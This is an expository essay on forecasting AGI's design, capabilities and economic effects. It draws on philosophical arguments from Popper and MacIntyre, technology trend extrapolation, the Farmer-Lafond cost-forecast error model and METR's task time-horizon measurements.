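# Forecasting the form of AGI, its capabilities and its economic effects

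## What an AGI forecast can be about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for a computer system that could do most of the mental work people do, about as well as they do it. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner traces the term to the early 2000s, when it marked a contrast with "narrow" AI programs, which each did one job, such as reading zip codes or filtering spam. The term has never had a single agreed meaning, but a common definition is a system that can do most economically valuable work, in many different fields, at least as well as people can. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a literature review from the research organization RAND, uses roughly this definition. Language models drafted most of the review's text, and the human researchers directed, checked and revised it.

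An AGI forecast states when AGI will exist, or how likely it is to exist by some date. AI researchers make these forecasts in surveys, volunteers on prediction platforms, and the companies that build AI in public. Sarma and colleagues report that the median on the platform Metaculus stood at about 2033 in early 2026, while AI researchers who answered a 2023 survey gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, the science journalist George Musser writes that OpenAI said in September 2026 that AGI may have arrived or become imminent with its new model, Astra. These dates are far apart partly because forecasters disagree about the technology and partly because they use the term "AGI" for different targets.

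An AGI forecast can be about form, capability or economic effect. Form is how a system is built. Capability is what it can do, whatever its design. Economic effect is the measurable change in output, productivity, wages or employment that AI causes once people use it. In aviation, a forecaster in 1935 might similarly have predicted that jet engines would power airliners (form), that airliners would cross the Atlantic nonstop in eight hours (capability), and that ocean liners would lose their passengers (economic effect). She could have been right about the ocean liners even if she was wrong about the engines.

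### The layers of form

The coarsest description of how an AI system is built is its paradigm, or general approach. Nearly all leading systems today use deep learning. Developers build a network of simple numerical units, and a training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections between them, called parameters, so that the network does better on its training examples. In the main older approach, symbolic AI, programmers write facts and rules by hand. Neurosymbolic designs combine the two approaches.

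Architecture is the internal design of the network. Today's large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, mostly use the transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A transformer takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention calculates how much weight each token should give to the tokens around it and uses those weights to blend in their information. In "because the soup was hot, Anna let it cool", the numbers for "it" can draw heavily on those for "soup". At the end, the model gives a probability for every possible next token. Little of this is specific to language, so the same mechanism also works on patches of an image.

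A forecast can also be about the training method. A language model first learns to predict the next word in enormous quantities of text, which requires grammar and, as Musser notes, considerable knowledge of the world. Developers usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens the behavior that scored well.

Writers do not always keep these layers separate. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), uses the current "paradigm" to mean a combination of large transformers, training on prediction, some reinforcement learning and some extra computation at run time. A "paradigm shift" could therefore mean a new architecture or the end of neural networks. Sarma and colleagues class Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, as a paradigm-shift advocate, but the system he proposes would still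 be a deep learning system. It would learn abstract representations of the world by observation instead of learning to predict tokens.

Two more layers concern the system as a whole. One is whether AGI will be a single system or many. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, argue that it may first appear as a "patchwork" of AI agents, none of them generally intelligent alone. In their example, a coordinating agent produces a financial report by assigning different agents to search for news and company filings, extract the figures and analyze trends, and then writes the summary itself. Their main reason is that a top model is too expensive for most tasks, so cheaper specialized agents will fill the gap. They also warn that a patchwork AGI may have no clear moment of arrival, which would make forecasts of its date hard to judge. *Position* (2026), a paper in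 favor of such multi-agent systems, adds that no single model leads on every benchmark. That is weak evidence, because one better model could change it, and the paper concedes that nobody has proved the multi-agent approach superior overall.

Finally, definitions of AGI differ on whether it must have physical skills or only be able to do work at a computer. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) points out that a system could threaten national security and still not qualify as AGI because it cannot fold clothes or drive a car.

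A forecast can be right about one of these layers and wrong about another. Suppose someone in 2018 had predicted that the most general AI systems of 2026 would be deep neural networks trained by playing games against themselves, like the champion Go programs of the time. They would have been right about the paradigm but mostly wrong about the training method, because today's systems got their breadth from predicting text, and trial and error was added later as a refinement. A forecaster who now expects AGI to be one giant transformer could likewise be right about the architecture but wrong that AGI will be a single model.

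### Capability, benchmarks and scaling

Capability forecasts don't specify a system's design, at least not explicitly. Someone can predict that by 2030 an AI system will do a month of a programmer's work unaided without predicting how that system will be designed.

Researchers track capability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. One of the best known is MMLU, a 2020 set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Sarma and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43 percent on it that year. GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in 2023, close to the roughly 90 percent that human experts score, and other leading models then also scored in the high 80s. MMLU had become saturated, meaning that it no longer separated the best systems from one another. Benaich (2026) observes in *State of AI Report 2026* that models now approach the maximum score within months on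 tests meant to challenge them for years.

Much of the confidence in capability forecasts comes from scaling. To scale a system is to build a bigger version of the same kind of thing, with more parameters, more training data and more compute, the amount of calculation that goes into it. (The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, one step of arithmetic.) As compute C rises, a language model's loss L, its average error in predicting the next token, falls roughly along a power law:

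L = a × C^(−b)

Researchers estimate the constants a and b from models they have already trained. If b were 0.05, each doubling of compute would cut the loss by the same proportion, about 3.4 percent, because 2^(−0.05) is about 0.966. A curve this regular is easy to extrapolate, but loss is not what people care about. Sarma and colleagues caution that it is unclear how either loss or benchmark scores relate to general intelligence.

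### From a working system to a changed economy

A capability can exist for a long time before it changes anything. Sarma and colleagues divide the path into three stages:

- Capability existence: the first time a system with the capability exists, probably inside the company that developed it.
- Operational deployment: the point at which the capability is part of widely used products or workflows, before broad effects on society.
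- Societal transformation: the point at which AI begins to affect productivity, labor markets, national security or geopolitics measurably and on a significant scale.

They write that computer scientists typically forecast when a capability will exist, while economists typically forecast when it will transform the economy. So a computer scientist who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts "no major labor impact until 2045" may both be correct.

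In 2030, a company could have a system that handles most office work as well as a good employee, but is expensive to run and has no settled rules on who is liable for its mistakes. Other firms might try it on single tasks, then spend years rebuilding their procedures around it, and employment figures might barely move until the mid-2040s. In that case, the researcher's forecast about capabilities and the economist's forecast about employment would both have been right.

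Such a gap has precedent. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. Software spreads faster than wiring, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, although signing up for a chatbot is a much smaller step than reorganizing a firm. Sarma and colleagues also allow that a sufficiently capable AI might speed up its own deployment, which would make the old lags a poor guide. The two forecasts do conflict if the researcher meant transformative AI, because the definition of that term includes a huge economic or social effect.

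Neither form nor the ingredients of a system have a place in this sequence. However, the RAND review mentions in a footnote that some frameworks add a fourth notion of AGI, which sets the threshold by inputs such as training compute. This appeals to policymakers because inputs are comparatively easy to observe and administer. The review still calls the notion crude, because a given amount of compute does not determine what a system can do, developers can game a threshold, and companies often keep the figures secret. Progress in algorithms makes the first of these problems worse every year. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a training run in 2030 would match a 2025 run 3^5, or 243, times its size, so a compute threshold written in 2025 would by then correspond to a far more capable system.

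### The dispute over what can be forecast

Some people think forecasters can predict what AI will do and how that will affect the economy, but not how engineers will build it. *Superintelligence Strategy* comes close to this view. It advises policymakers to track specific capabilities (sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology, fully autonomous AI research) instead of waiting for an AGI threshold. Toner likewise wants people to name concrete milestones. But their objection is that the word AGI is vague, not that nobody can foresee a design.

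Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence, which they define as systems that outperform large groups of human experts: further scaling, a change of paradigm, collectives of agents, and AI that improves AI. They write that scaling is the only route that at least allows forecasters to fit a model to historical data. The main uncertainty they list for a change of paradigm is the unpredictability of technological progress.

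Yet they also describe the architecture of a possible human-level AGI as "more concrete than ever (but not certain)". That fits the more moderate position that form can be predicted a short way ahead, once the parts exist. Air Street Capital's *State of AI Report*, an annual review from a venture capital firm, has made forecasts of this kind since 2018. Its 2020 edition predicted that attention-based networks would move from language into computer vision and achieve the best results there. *The Calls We Got Right*, also from the State of AI Report, counts this as a success, citing Google's Vision Transformer. But the prediction covered only one layer of form and came only a few weeks ahead, since Google's researchers posted their paper in October 2020, the same month as the forecast.

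Others doubt that anyone can forecast capability separately from form. In the survey of opinion by Sarma and colleagues, people who think current architectures will suffice expect AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s, while people who think deep learning will hit fundamental limits expect it in the 2050s or later. Much of the disagreement about dates comes from disagreement about design. The remark about historical data supports the same doubt, because if only scaling gives forecasters a curve to fit, their forecast holds only as long as the design stays roughly the same.

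The most thorough skeptics think none of the three targets can be forecast. Some AI researchers, according to Sarma and colleagues, object that AGI is not a coherent threshold, because systems are expert at some tasks and poor at others and there is no agreed way to combine the results. Sarma and colleagues themselves rate specific AGI dates and economic forecasts low for robustness, and the continuation of scaling laws medium. They rate trends in compute and investment high, along with the general shift of forecasts toward earlier dates. These ratings measure how consistent and independent a signal is, not whether it will prove accurate. The review still recommends forecasting as a way to structure preparation.

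### A forecast nobody can score

All of this assumes that a forecast has resolution criteria, the written conditions for deciding whether it has come true. Air Street Capital published its 2026 State of AI Report on October 8, with nine forecasts for the following year. The report's public scorecard, *AI predictions for 2027*, states one of them only as "AGI 2027" and gives no definition, threshold or test.

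The State of AI Report requires each of its predictions to be checkable within about a year, with "a named event, a threshold, a deadline". Another of its nine predictions is that after a month of working for customers, an agent will fail at new tasks half as often as before, with no upgrade to the underlying model. People could disagree about which tasks count, but the prediction gives a number to check. "AGI 2027" gives a year, but people define AGI in incompatible ways, and the report will itself judge whether that prediction came true.

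People would grade the forecast differently depending on what they mean by AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that the language models of the time were already AGI, because they could do things beyond their direct training. On that view, AGI already existed when the forecast was made. Joscha Bach, an AGI pioneer whom Musser quotes, wants a system that has read far less than a person and learns much better, and he does not think today's machines qualify. Toner imagines three people who use the term differently. One means an OpenAI model from 2025 with access to tools, another means AI that could run civilization without humans, and the third means a machine that works exactly like the human brain, consciousness included. The third definition is about form, so no capability a system shows in 2027 could settle whether it had been met.

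The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made the opposite forecast in *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027. He and Air Street Capital can both count their forecasts as correct if each judges by their own definition of AGI.

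## Can an invention be described before it is made?

Clear resolution criteria let people score a forecast, but they don't help anyone make a good one. Several philosophers have argued that nobody can rationally predict what people will discover. If they are right and AGI depends on an idea nobody has had yet, no one can say today how it will be built.

### Popper's argument

The best-known version comes from the philosopher of science Karl Popper. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he attacked Marxism and other theories on which history follows laws that reveal where it is going. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* sets it out, his argument runs roughly as follows:

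1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of human history.
2. No scientific predictor, human or otherwise, can predict its own future results.
3. Therefore, no society can scientifically predict what it will come to know.
4. Therefore, no society can scientifically predict the future course of its own history.

The argument depends mostly on step 2. Suppose a physicist predicts in 2026 that her colleagues will accept a new equation in 2036, and she writes down the equation and the reasons for accepting it. Then she has discovered it in 2026, so it is no longer a future discovery. If she leaves the equation out, she has predicted only that physicists will learn something.

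Popper claimed to have shown all this "for strictly logical reasons". Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that logic alone cannot show it. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later but do not know now, then nobody has any of it now, but the definition does not show that there will be any. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells his students that they will miss some exam questions because they can't know the answers to questions whose answers they don't know. The students might still know every answer. The article accepts that unforeseen discoveries will probably keep shaping history, but only as a conjecture from past experience.

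That objection is important for AGI, because Popper's argument applies only to ideas that haven't been discovered yet. If engineers already have all the ideas they need, and lack only the money, chips and testing, then step 2 doesn't prevent anyone from describing the finished system. Whether they have those ideas is a question about AI that we can't settle by Popper's logic.

### The wheel

The moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gives a more vivid version in *After Virtue* (1981), with an example he credits to Popper. Someone in the Old Stone Age predicts that within ten years somebody will invent the wheel. A companion asks what a wheel is, and the forecaster describes a rim, spokes, a hub and perhaps an axle. He then realizes that he has just invented the wheel, so nobody else will. MacIntyre concludes that nobody can predict an invention that depends on a radically new concept, since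 the prediction would have to contain the concept.

MacIntyre limits his claim to "radically" new inventions because people imagined flying machines long before anyone built one. He argues that anyone who knows what a bird is and what a machine is can combine the two ideas, so the flying machine was new but not radically new. He also limits the claim to rationally grounded predictions, which excludes a storyteller's lucky guess. Both replies are reasonable, but they narrow the claim considerably. Many inventions combine familiar concepts, and MacIntyre gives forecasters no way to tell in advance whether the next one will.

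MacIntyre's own example from computing shows how hard the line is to draw. He argues that nobody could have rationally predicted the 1930s proof in which Alan Turing laid the basis of computer science, so nobody could have predicted the technology that depended on it. He makes a possible exception for Charles Babbage, who designed a general-purpose mechanical computer in the 1830s. He is right that this exception would not affect his conceptual point, but it would determine whether the point applied to computers.

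The story also treats having an idea as the same as making it work. Scientific American's *Why It Took So Long to Invent the Wheel* dates the wheel to only about 3500 BC, when people were already casting metal alloys and building canals. The difficulty was connecting a stable platform to a rolling cylinder, which was itself easy to think of. Babbage likewise drew his engine in detail but never finished building it. Once an idea exists, a forecaster can predict the working machine without inventing anything, even if the machine is a century away.

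MacIntyre also argues from mathematics. He claims that a program that picks out unproved formulas that somebody will prove within ten years would need a general procedure for separating provable formulas from the rest. The logician Alonzo Church showed that no such procedure exists for arithmetic. But his result excludes only a procedure that gives the right answer for every formula. A program could still pick out some of the provable ones, and a mathematician can still judge that a certain conjecture will probably be proved within the decade. So it doesn't follow that the future of mathematics is logically unpredictable.

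### Questions nobody can ask yet

In *Unknowability*, which First Things' *What Science Cannot Know* summarizes, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher extends the argument from answers to questions. He argues that each discovery raises questions that nobody could have framed before it. Aristotle could not have pondered quantum electrodynamics. The Romans could not have predicted how computers would affect social and economic life, because they had never conceived of an electronic computer. Similarly, a present-day list of possible AGI designs might omit the right one because that design depends on a concept that nobody has.

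Rescher accepts, though, that people can sometimes predict that a discovery will come, and he is confident that future science will predict and control nature better than ours does. He denies only that we can know how it will do so. This is very close to saying that people can forecast capability but not form.

He also describes a trade-off between detail and certainty. Someone who looks at a tree may be fairly sure that it is between 20 and 30 feet tall, and almost certain that it is between 15 and 35. Similarly, "AGI will be some kind of neural network" is a safer forecast than "AGI will be a transformer", because every transformer is a neural network. But the safer forecast may be too vague for an engineer or a regulator to use.

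Capabilities are still hard to foresee, even for experts. In one of Rescher's cases, the Nobel-winning physicist Robert Millikan wrongly dismissed Frederick Soddy's speculations about atomic bombs, calling it highly improbable that there was much subatomic energy to tap. Soddy was right about the capability, even though he could not have explained how a bomb would work, because nobody had yet discovered nuclear fission.

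### What a forecaster can still say

So nobody can fully describe a radically new idea before someone has it. But most forecasts are much less ambitious than a full description.

A forecaster can state what an invention will do without knowing how to make it. MacIntyre's Stone Age speaker could have predicted a device that would let two people move a load that then took ten, without inventing the wheel. Mises Wire mentions people at the start of the twentieth century who predicted television without knowing how to make a set. Joseph Martino, who wrote a standard textbook on technological forecasting, defines a technological forecast without including how engineers will achieve the result.

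But saying what an invention would do is not the same as forecasting that it will be made. The Adam Smith Institute's *Future Inventions* accepts Popper's argument and lists inventions its author would like to see, including a low-energy desalinator and a molecule that finds cancer cells and stops them growing. The author argues that what people want influences what they research, and so which knowledge grows. That is a reason to expect more progress on AGI, which companies are spending heavily to build, than on something nobody wants. But people also wanted to turn lead into gold, and alchemists tried for centuries and failed. The article acknowledges that nobody knows whether the inventions on its list are possible.

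Physics can sometimes supply that missing evidence. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, uses the term "exploratory engineering" for the study of what known physical laws would allow people to build with tools they do not yet have. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's work on space travel, published in 1903, is a good example of the approach. A rocket's gain in speed, Δv, depends on the speed of its exhaust, v, and on its mass before and after it burns its fuel:

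Δv = v × ln(m_before / m_after)

Reaching orbit takes roughly 9.4 kilometers per second, including losses to gravity and air. An engine that burns hydrogen and oxygen has an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometers per second. The rocket must therefore weigh about 8.5 times as much at launch as when its fuel runs out, so about 88 percent of its launch weight must be propellant. That is difficult but not absurd, and someone could do the calculation decades before anyone could build the rocket. The calculation showed that orbit was possible, but not when anyone would get there or what kind of rocket they would use. Tsiolkovsky proposed hydrogen as the fuel, but the rocket that launched the first satellite in 1957 burned kerosene.

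This method is less useful for AGI. Physics clearly permits human-level intelligence, because human brains have it and run on about 20 watts. But there is no equivalent of the rocket equation that predicts a neural network's capabilities from its design. In a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, a now-closed research center at Oxford, Drexler advised readers who want to understand the prospects of AI to "focus on services, not implementations", meaning the functions AI performs.

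A forecaster can also predict a new combination of existing parts, which is consistent with MacIntyre's remarks about flying machines. The "patchwork" AGI of Tomašev and colleagues is a forecast of this sort, since AI agents and ways of coordinating them are already in use. But if a design can include or omit each of ten components, there are 2^10, or 1,024, possible designs, even before considering how to connect the parts. A forecaster could describe all of them today and still have little idea which will succeed.

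Instead of choosing one, she can spread probabilities over the candidates and keep a share for designs she hasn't thought of. As an invented example, she might give 45 percent to a system built mainly on transformers, 30 percent to deep learning with some other architecture, 10 percent to a neurosymbolic hybrid and 15 percent to "none of these". Popper's argument doesn't apply to this kind of forecast, because if AGI arrives in a form that no one had conceived in 2026, she will have given that outcome 15 percent without describing it.

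It does leave her with little basis for the 15 percent, because she can't study a concept she doesn't have. At best, she can check how often earlier forecasters left the winning design off their lists, but the record of such forecasts for AI is short.

### Prosaic AGI

In November 2016, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that the design that leads to AGI might already be known. He used the term "prosaic AGI" for a system that can replicate human behavior but whose construction reveals no "fundamentally new ideas about the nature of intelligence" (quoted in AISafety.info's *What is prosaic alignment?*). He had in mind systems that learn by existing methods, with far more computing power and a lot of adjustment.

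His main reason was that over the previous 30 years, learning algorithms with plenty of data and computation had done surprisingly well against approaches that required programmers to understand how thinking works. He also saw no convincing argument that prosaic AGI was impossible. He thought that someone in 1990, if forced to describe a concrete way that AGI might work, could easily have given a 10 to 20 percent probability to the methods that looked promising in 2016. He made this judgment in hindsight, and it doesn't show that anyone actually made such a forecast.

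Christiano claimed only that the chance of prosaic AGI was more than 10 percent. He wanted to persuade researchers to start work on making such systems safe without waiting for the details, and he argued that a forecast of AGI's form can be useful for this even if it is probably wrong. If the most likely design has a probability of 25 percent, researchers who prepare only for that design have a one in four chance that their work will apply. If they knew for certain which design was coming, they could do at most four times as well. In general, knowing the design in advance improves their prospects by a factor of at most 1/p, where p is the probability of the most likely design.

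People often improve things without understanding them, which makes his idea more plausible. The University of Exeter's *Wheel engineering* describes an experiment in which 14 chains of five French students tried to make a wheel roll down a track faster by moving weights along its four spokes. Each student had five attempts, and everyone after the first in a chain saw the previous student's last two settings. The wheels got faster along the chains, although the students' grasp of the physics did not improve. AI developers work somewhat similarly when they adjust a training method and keep whatever scores better. But the students were given a wheel and four weights to move, so the experiment doesn't show whether people could arrive at a new design without a theory.

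Events since 2016 have mostly matched Christiano's forecast. At the time, the most celebrated AI systems each mastered a single game. Developers have since used trained neural networks and vastly more compute to build systems that write software, answer expert-level exam questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Christiano was less accurate about the training method. He expected a superhuman system to be trained mainly by reinforcement learning, whereas today's models got most of their breadth from predicting text.

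These systems still do not settle the question, partly because people disagree about whether they are AGI. If everyone accepted that OpenAI's Astra was AGI, Christiano would be proved right. But researchers such as Yann LeCun and Joscha Bach think that something important is missing. If they are right, the missing piece could be another adjustment of the kind developers make every month, or it could be a concept as new as the wheel once was. Good results from present methods are evidence that an adjustment would be enough, but they can't rule out the need for a new concept.

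It is also unclear what counts as a fundamentally new idea. The transformer, which appeared the year after Christiano wrote, was a new architecture, but it fits his definition fairly well because it relied on existing techniques: neural networks, gradient-based training and attention. AISafety.info defines "prosaic" more strictly, to mean that the techniques already in use are "sufficient to produce AGI if scaled far enough". Under that definition, someone in 2016 who expected developers only to scale up the networks of the day would have been wrong, because developers changed the architecture first.

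### From inventions to societies

Popper's argument applies to forecasts of AGI's economic effects as well as its design. Its conclusion is that the course of society can't be predicted, and the unpredictability of future knowledge is a step towards that conclusion. So people who use the argument to dismiss forecasts of AGI's design can't consistently make confident predictions about employment, even if they think economic effects are easier to predict. Rescher's Romans, likewise, could foresee neither the computer nor its effects.

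An invention's effects may be hard to predict even after it has been made. *You can't predict the future by inventing it* argues that nobody, including its inventor, can predict an invention's long-term impact. The essay is a response to the physicist Dennis Gabor, who wrote in 1963 that the future cannot be predicted but futures can be invented. Its claim is too strong for direct effects, since it was easy to foresee that digital cameras would hurt film sales. It is more convincing about effects that depend on what other people later build with the invention.

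*Secular Stories Part 3*, in The North American Anglican, lists MacIntyre's sources of unpredictability other than new concepts as people's own undecided actions, the game-like character of social life and pure chance. All of them affect an economic forecast. An AI company can't be sure how many customers it will have next year if it hasn't decided what to charge, and its rivals have good reason to hide their plans. MacIntyre still allows that more modest predictions are possible, and thinks people could not plan their lives without them.

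According to the philosopher Lohse (2025), in *Social Emergence and Unpredictability*, the real dispute is whether social scientists can predict roughly, and with some probability, how a social system will develop. Nobody in his field expects to predict exactly what an organization will do on a given day. Lohse examines arguments that even rough prediction is impossible, based on the opacity of social systems, on chaos and on the lack of laws connecting individuals to societies. He finds that all of these arguments fail when checked against what social scientists actually do.

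He discusses the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which simulated households move if too many of their neighbors belong to the other group. The neighborhoods separate even when households are happy to live among a majority of the other group, and a researcher who runs the simulation can predict this pattern before it appears in a real town. But the simulation works because the households' rules stay the same. A new technology can change what people want and what they can do, so Popper's argument still holds despite Lohse's criticisms of the other arguments.

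Popper did accept conditional predictions, which are predictions that one thing will follow if another happens. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought most scientific predictions were of this kind. Astronomers can predict an eclipse without any "if" only because the solar system is isolated and repeats itself, while modern society is neither isolated nor repetitive. "If software can do a bookkeeper's whole job for a tenth of the wage, firms will employ fewer bookkeepers" is a conditional prediction. Predicting that "half of all bookkeepers will lose their jobs by 2032" also requires predicting when the software will arrive, what it will cost and what the law will allow.

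Some economic forecasts can still be useful when the forecaster knows nothing about a new design. Suppose the forecaster who kept 15 percent for "none of these" thinks that, under every design on her list, AGI would have a 60 percent chance of cutting office employment sharply within ten years. The listed designs contribute 0.85 × 0.6, or 51 percent, to her overall probability. Whatever the unknown design is, it adds between 0 and 15 percentage points, so the total must lie between 51 and 66 percent.

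The 60 percent is the weak point because it depends on how firms reorganize, which new kinds of work people invent and how governments respond. People will learn things about all three that they don't know now, and a list of possible AGI designs doesn't reduce that uncertainty.

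## Forecasting capability without naming a design

In 1969, Joseph Martino, a US Air Force major, explained what a technological forecast should contain. The forecaster predicts the characteristics of a useful machine, such as its speed or efficiency, and the date by which it will have them. She can leave out how the machine will achieve them, and may even predict performance beyond the physical limits of every device in use, on the assumption that somebody will invent one with different limits. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) adapts Martino's definition and adds materials, processes and the speed at which a technology spreads.

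A forecast of this kind contains no new idea about design, so Popper's argument doesn't rule it out. The evidence for it comes from past performance, usually plotted as a curve.

### One curve for each device, another across devices

The performance of a single technical approach often follows an S-shaped growth curve. Progress is slow while engineers deal with the first difficulties, then fast, then slow again as the device nears some natural limit. A common formula for this is the logistic curve:

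P(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here P is performance at time t, L is the limit, k sets the steepness, and t₀ is the time when performance reaches half of L. Far below the limit, the curve is almost identical to an exponential, so two devices with limits of 100 and 1,000 can have nearly the same early record. Martino warned that forecasters often recognize the bend only in retrospect.

He instead plotted a series of different devices that do the same job. For lighting, he plotted each new lamp's efficiency, in lumens per watt, against the year it appeared. Edison's carbon-filament bulbs gave roughly 2 lumens per watt, later tungsten bulbs about 15, and fluorescent tubes more than 50. Each type's efficiency leveled off, but the line through the successive types kept rising. Improvements to an existing device usually added a few percent at a time, while a new type often doubled performance.

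This longer trend can continue even if nobody knows what the next device will be, because most of its causes don't depend on any one device. People want cheaper light, firms earn money by supplying it, and many laboratories try rival approaches at once. When one approach levels off, the reward for replacing it grows. In 1969, light-emitting diodes were dim red indicator lamps. A forecaster at the time could have extended the trend without guessing that white ones would pass 100 lumens per watt in the 2000s, but she could not have used it to predict how long a fluorescent tube factory would stay in business.

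*Anticipating the Next Technology* (2021) notes that the products on such plots often fall close to a single curve, even though they come from different manufacturers and use different designs. Martino found that even the SR-71, a spy plane Lockheed developed in secret, lay near the trend for combat aircraft.

Martino's chart for transport aircraft shows how the method can fail. Their top speed had stayed at about 550 knots throughout the 1960s, because drag rises sharply near the speed of sound. Martino expected the planned American supersonic airliner, at nearly three times the speed of sound, to bring top speed back to the older trend. Congress cut off its funding in 1971, and apart from a few Concordes and Soviet Tu-144s, airliners have stayed below the speed of sound since. Martino had given public opposition to supersonic flight as an example of a change that would make extrapolation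 useless. He also pointed out that payload multiplied by speed, which is closer to what airlines pay for, had grown steadily while top speed stayed the same. So a forecaster who avoids choosing a design still has to choose a measure and judge whether the conditions behind the trend will last.

### How fast the errors grow

A trend line alone does not tell anyone how far to trust it. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out the likely errors for one kind of trend, the falling cost of a technology. They treat the logarithm of its unit cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

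y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Each year the log cost changes by a constant μ, which is negative if the technology is getting cheaper, plus a random shock n with standard deviation σ. The shocks are permanent, so after a bad year costs continue from their new level and have no tendency to return to the old trend line.

The forecaster estimates μ as the average of the last m yearly changes and extends it τ years ahead. If the shocks are independent, the variance of her error is roughly

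σ² × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ comes from the shocks that will accumulate before the forecast date, which would be there even if she knew μ exactly. The τ²/m comes from her imperfect estimate of μ. An error in the slope produces a forecast error proportional to τ, and squaring it gives τ². The two terms are equal when she looks as far ahead as her record goes back. (She must also estimate σ from the same record, which multiplies the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated variance, by (m − 1)/(m − 3). That factor is 2 when m is 5 and close to 1 when m is large.)

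Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. They made 6,391 forecasts from past dates, looking up to 20 years ahead and using only the six most recent years of costs at each date. The errors grew about as predicted as the forecasts looked further ahead, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the simple formula implies, because years of fast or slow improvement tend to come in runs. A version of the model that allows for these runs fits much better.

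Solar panels make a good worked example. In 2013 they cost $0.82 per watt of capacity. Their log cost had fallen by about 0.10 a year, σ was 0.15, and there were 33 years of data. For a forecast of the price in 2030, τ is 17:

- Median price: 0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 17) ≈ $0.15
- Error term: 17 + 17²/33 ≈ 25.8
- Standard deviation of the log price: 0.15 × √25.8 ≈ 0.76

A standard deviation of 0.76 in the logarithm is a factor of about 2.1 in the price, so the one-standard-deviation range around the forecast of 15 cents is 7 to 32 cents. Allowing for runs of good and bad years widens the range to between 5 and 42 cents. It also raises the chance that panels will cost more in 2030 than in 2013 from about 1 percent to about 5 percent, the figure Farmer and Lafond give.

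Their results are encouraging for forecasters who don't know the next design, because the method uses no engineering information. But they started with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 that showed no clear improvement, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks, and over long horizons progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast. The method was also tested on cost data, and dollars per watt is a much steadier unit than any measure of intelligence.

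AI also has a short record. The best-known capability trend starts in 2019, so m is about 7. If AI capability behaved like these costs, half of the error variance in a forecast for 2033 would come from uncertainty about the slope.

### METR's time horizon

That trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Its measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, where length means the time a skilled human needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

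1. METR assembles well over a hundred self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score.
2. It pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For some tasks it has only estimates.
3. It runs each AI agent six times on each task.
4. It fits a logistic curve to the agent's success rate against human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50 percent.

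If H is the 50 percent horizon, the fitted chance of success on a task that takes a human h hours has the form

p = 1 / (1 + (h/H)^β)

where β measures how quickly the agent's success falls off on longer tasks. With H at two hours and β at 1 (an invented value), the agent would complete 80 percent of half-hour tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour tasks. The horizon measures difficulty, not how long the agent runs, and agents usually finish several times faster than people. An agent using GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

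METR plots each model's horizon against its release date to show a trend across successive models, like Martino's line for lamps. METR first estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the estimated pace rose considerably when METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones in early 2026. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a doubling time of about 129 days since 2023, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 104 to 158 days. That is about sevenfold growth a year, with an interval of about fivefold to elevenfold.

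The time horizon is now saturating, as ordinary benchmarks do. METR first reported a horizon of 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, then corrected a statistical mistake and lowered it to about 12 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In June, METR (2026) tried Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. By the autumn, METR (2026) was judging Mythos 5.2 mainly by an open-ended contest to train a small language model quickly and by information from its developer, Anthropic. In the full title of its November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

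Critics object to METR's choice of tasks, and METR accepts much of the criticism. Most jobs involve other people and results that a program can't score, and agents do worse on such messy work. The timed professionals also start each task without background knowledge, as a new contractor would, so an experienced employee might finish a two-hour task sooner. METR answers that it has found similar exponential trends in other fields, although the time horizons themselves differ greatly. Those trends support the estimated growth rate, but they give no reason to think that an AI with an eight-hour horizon can do a day of ordinary office work.

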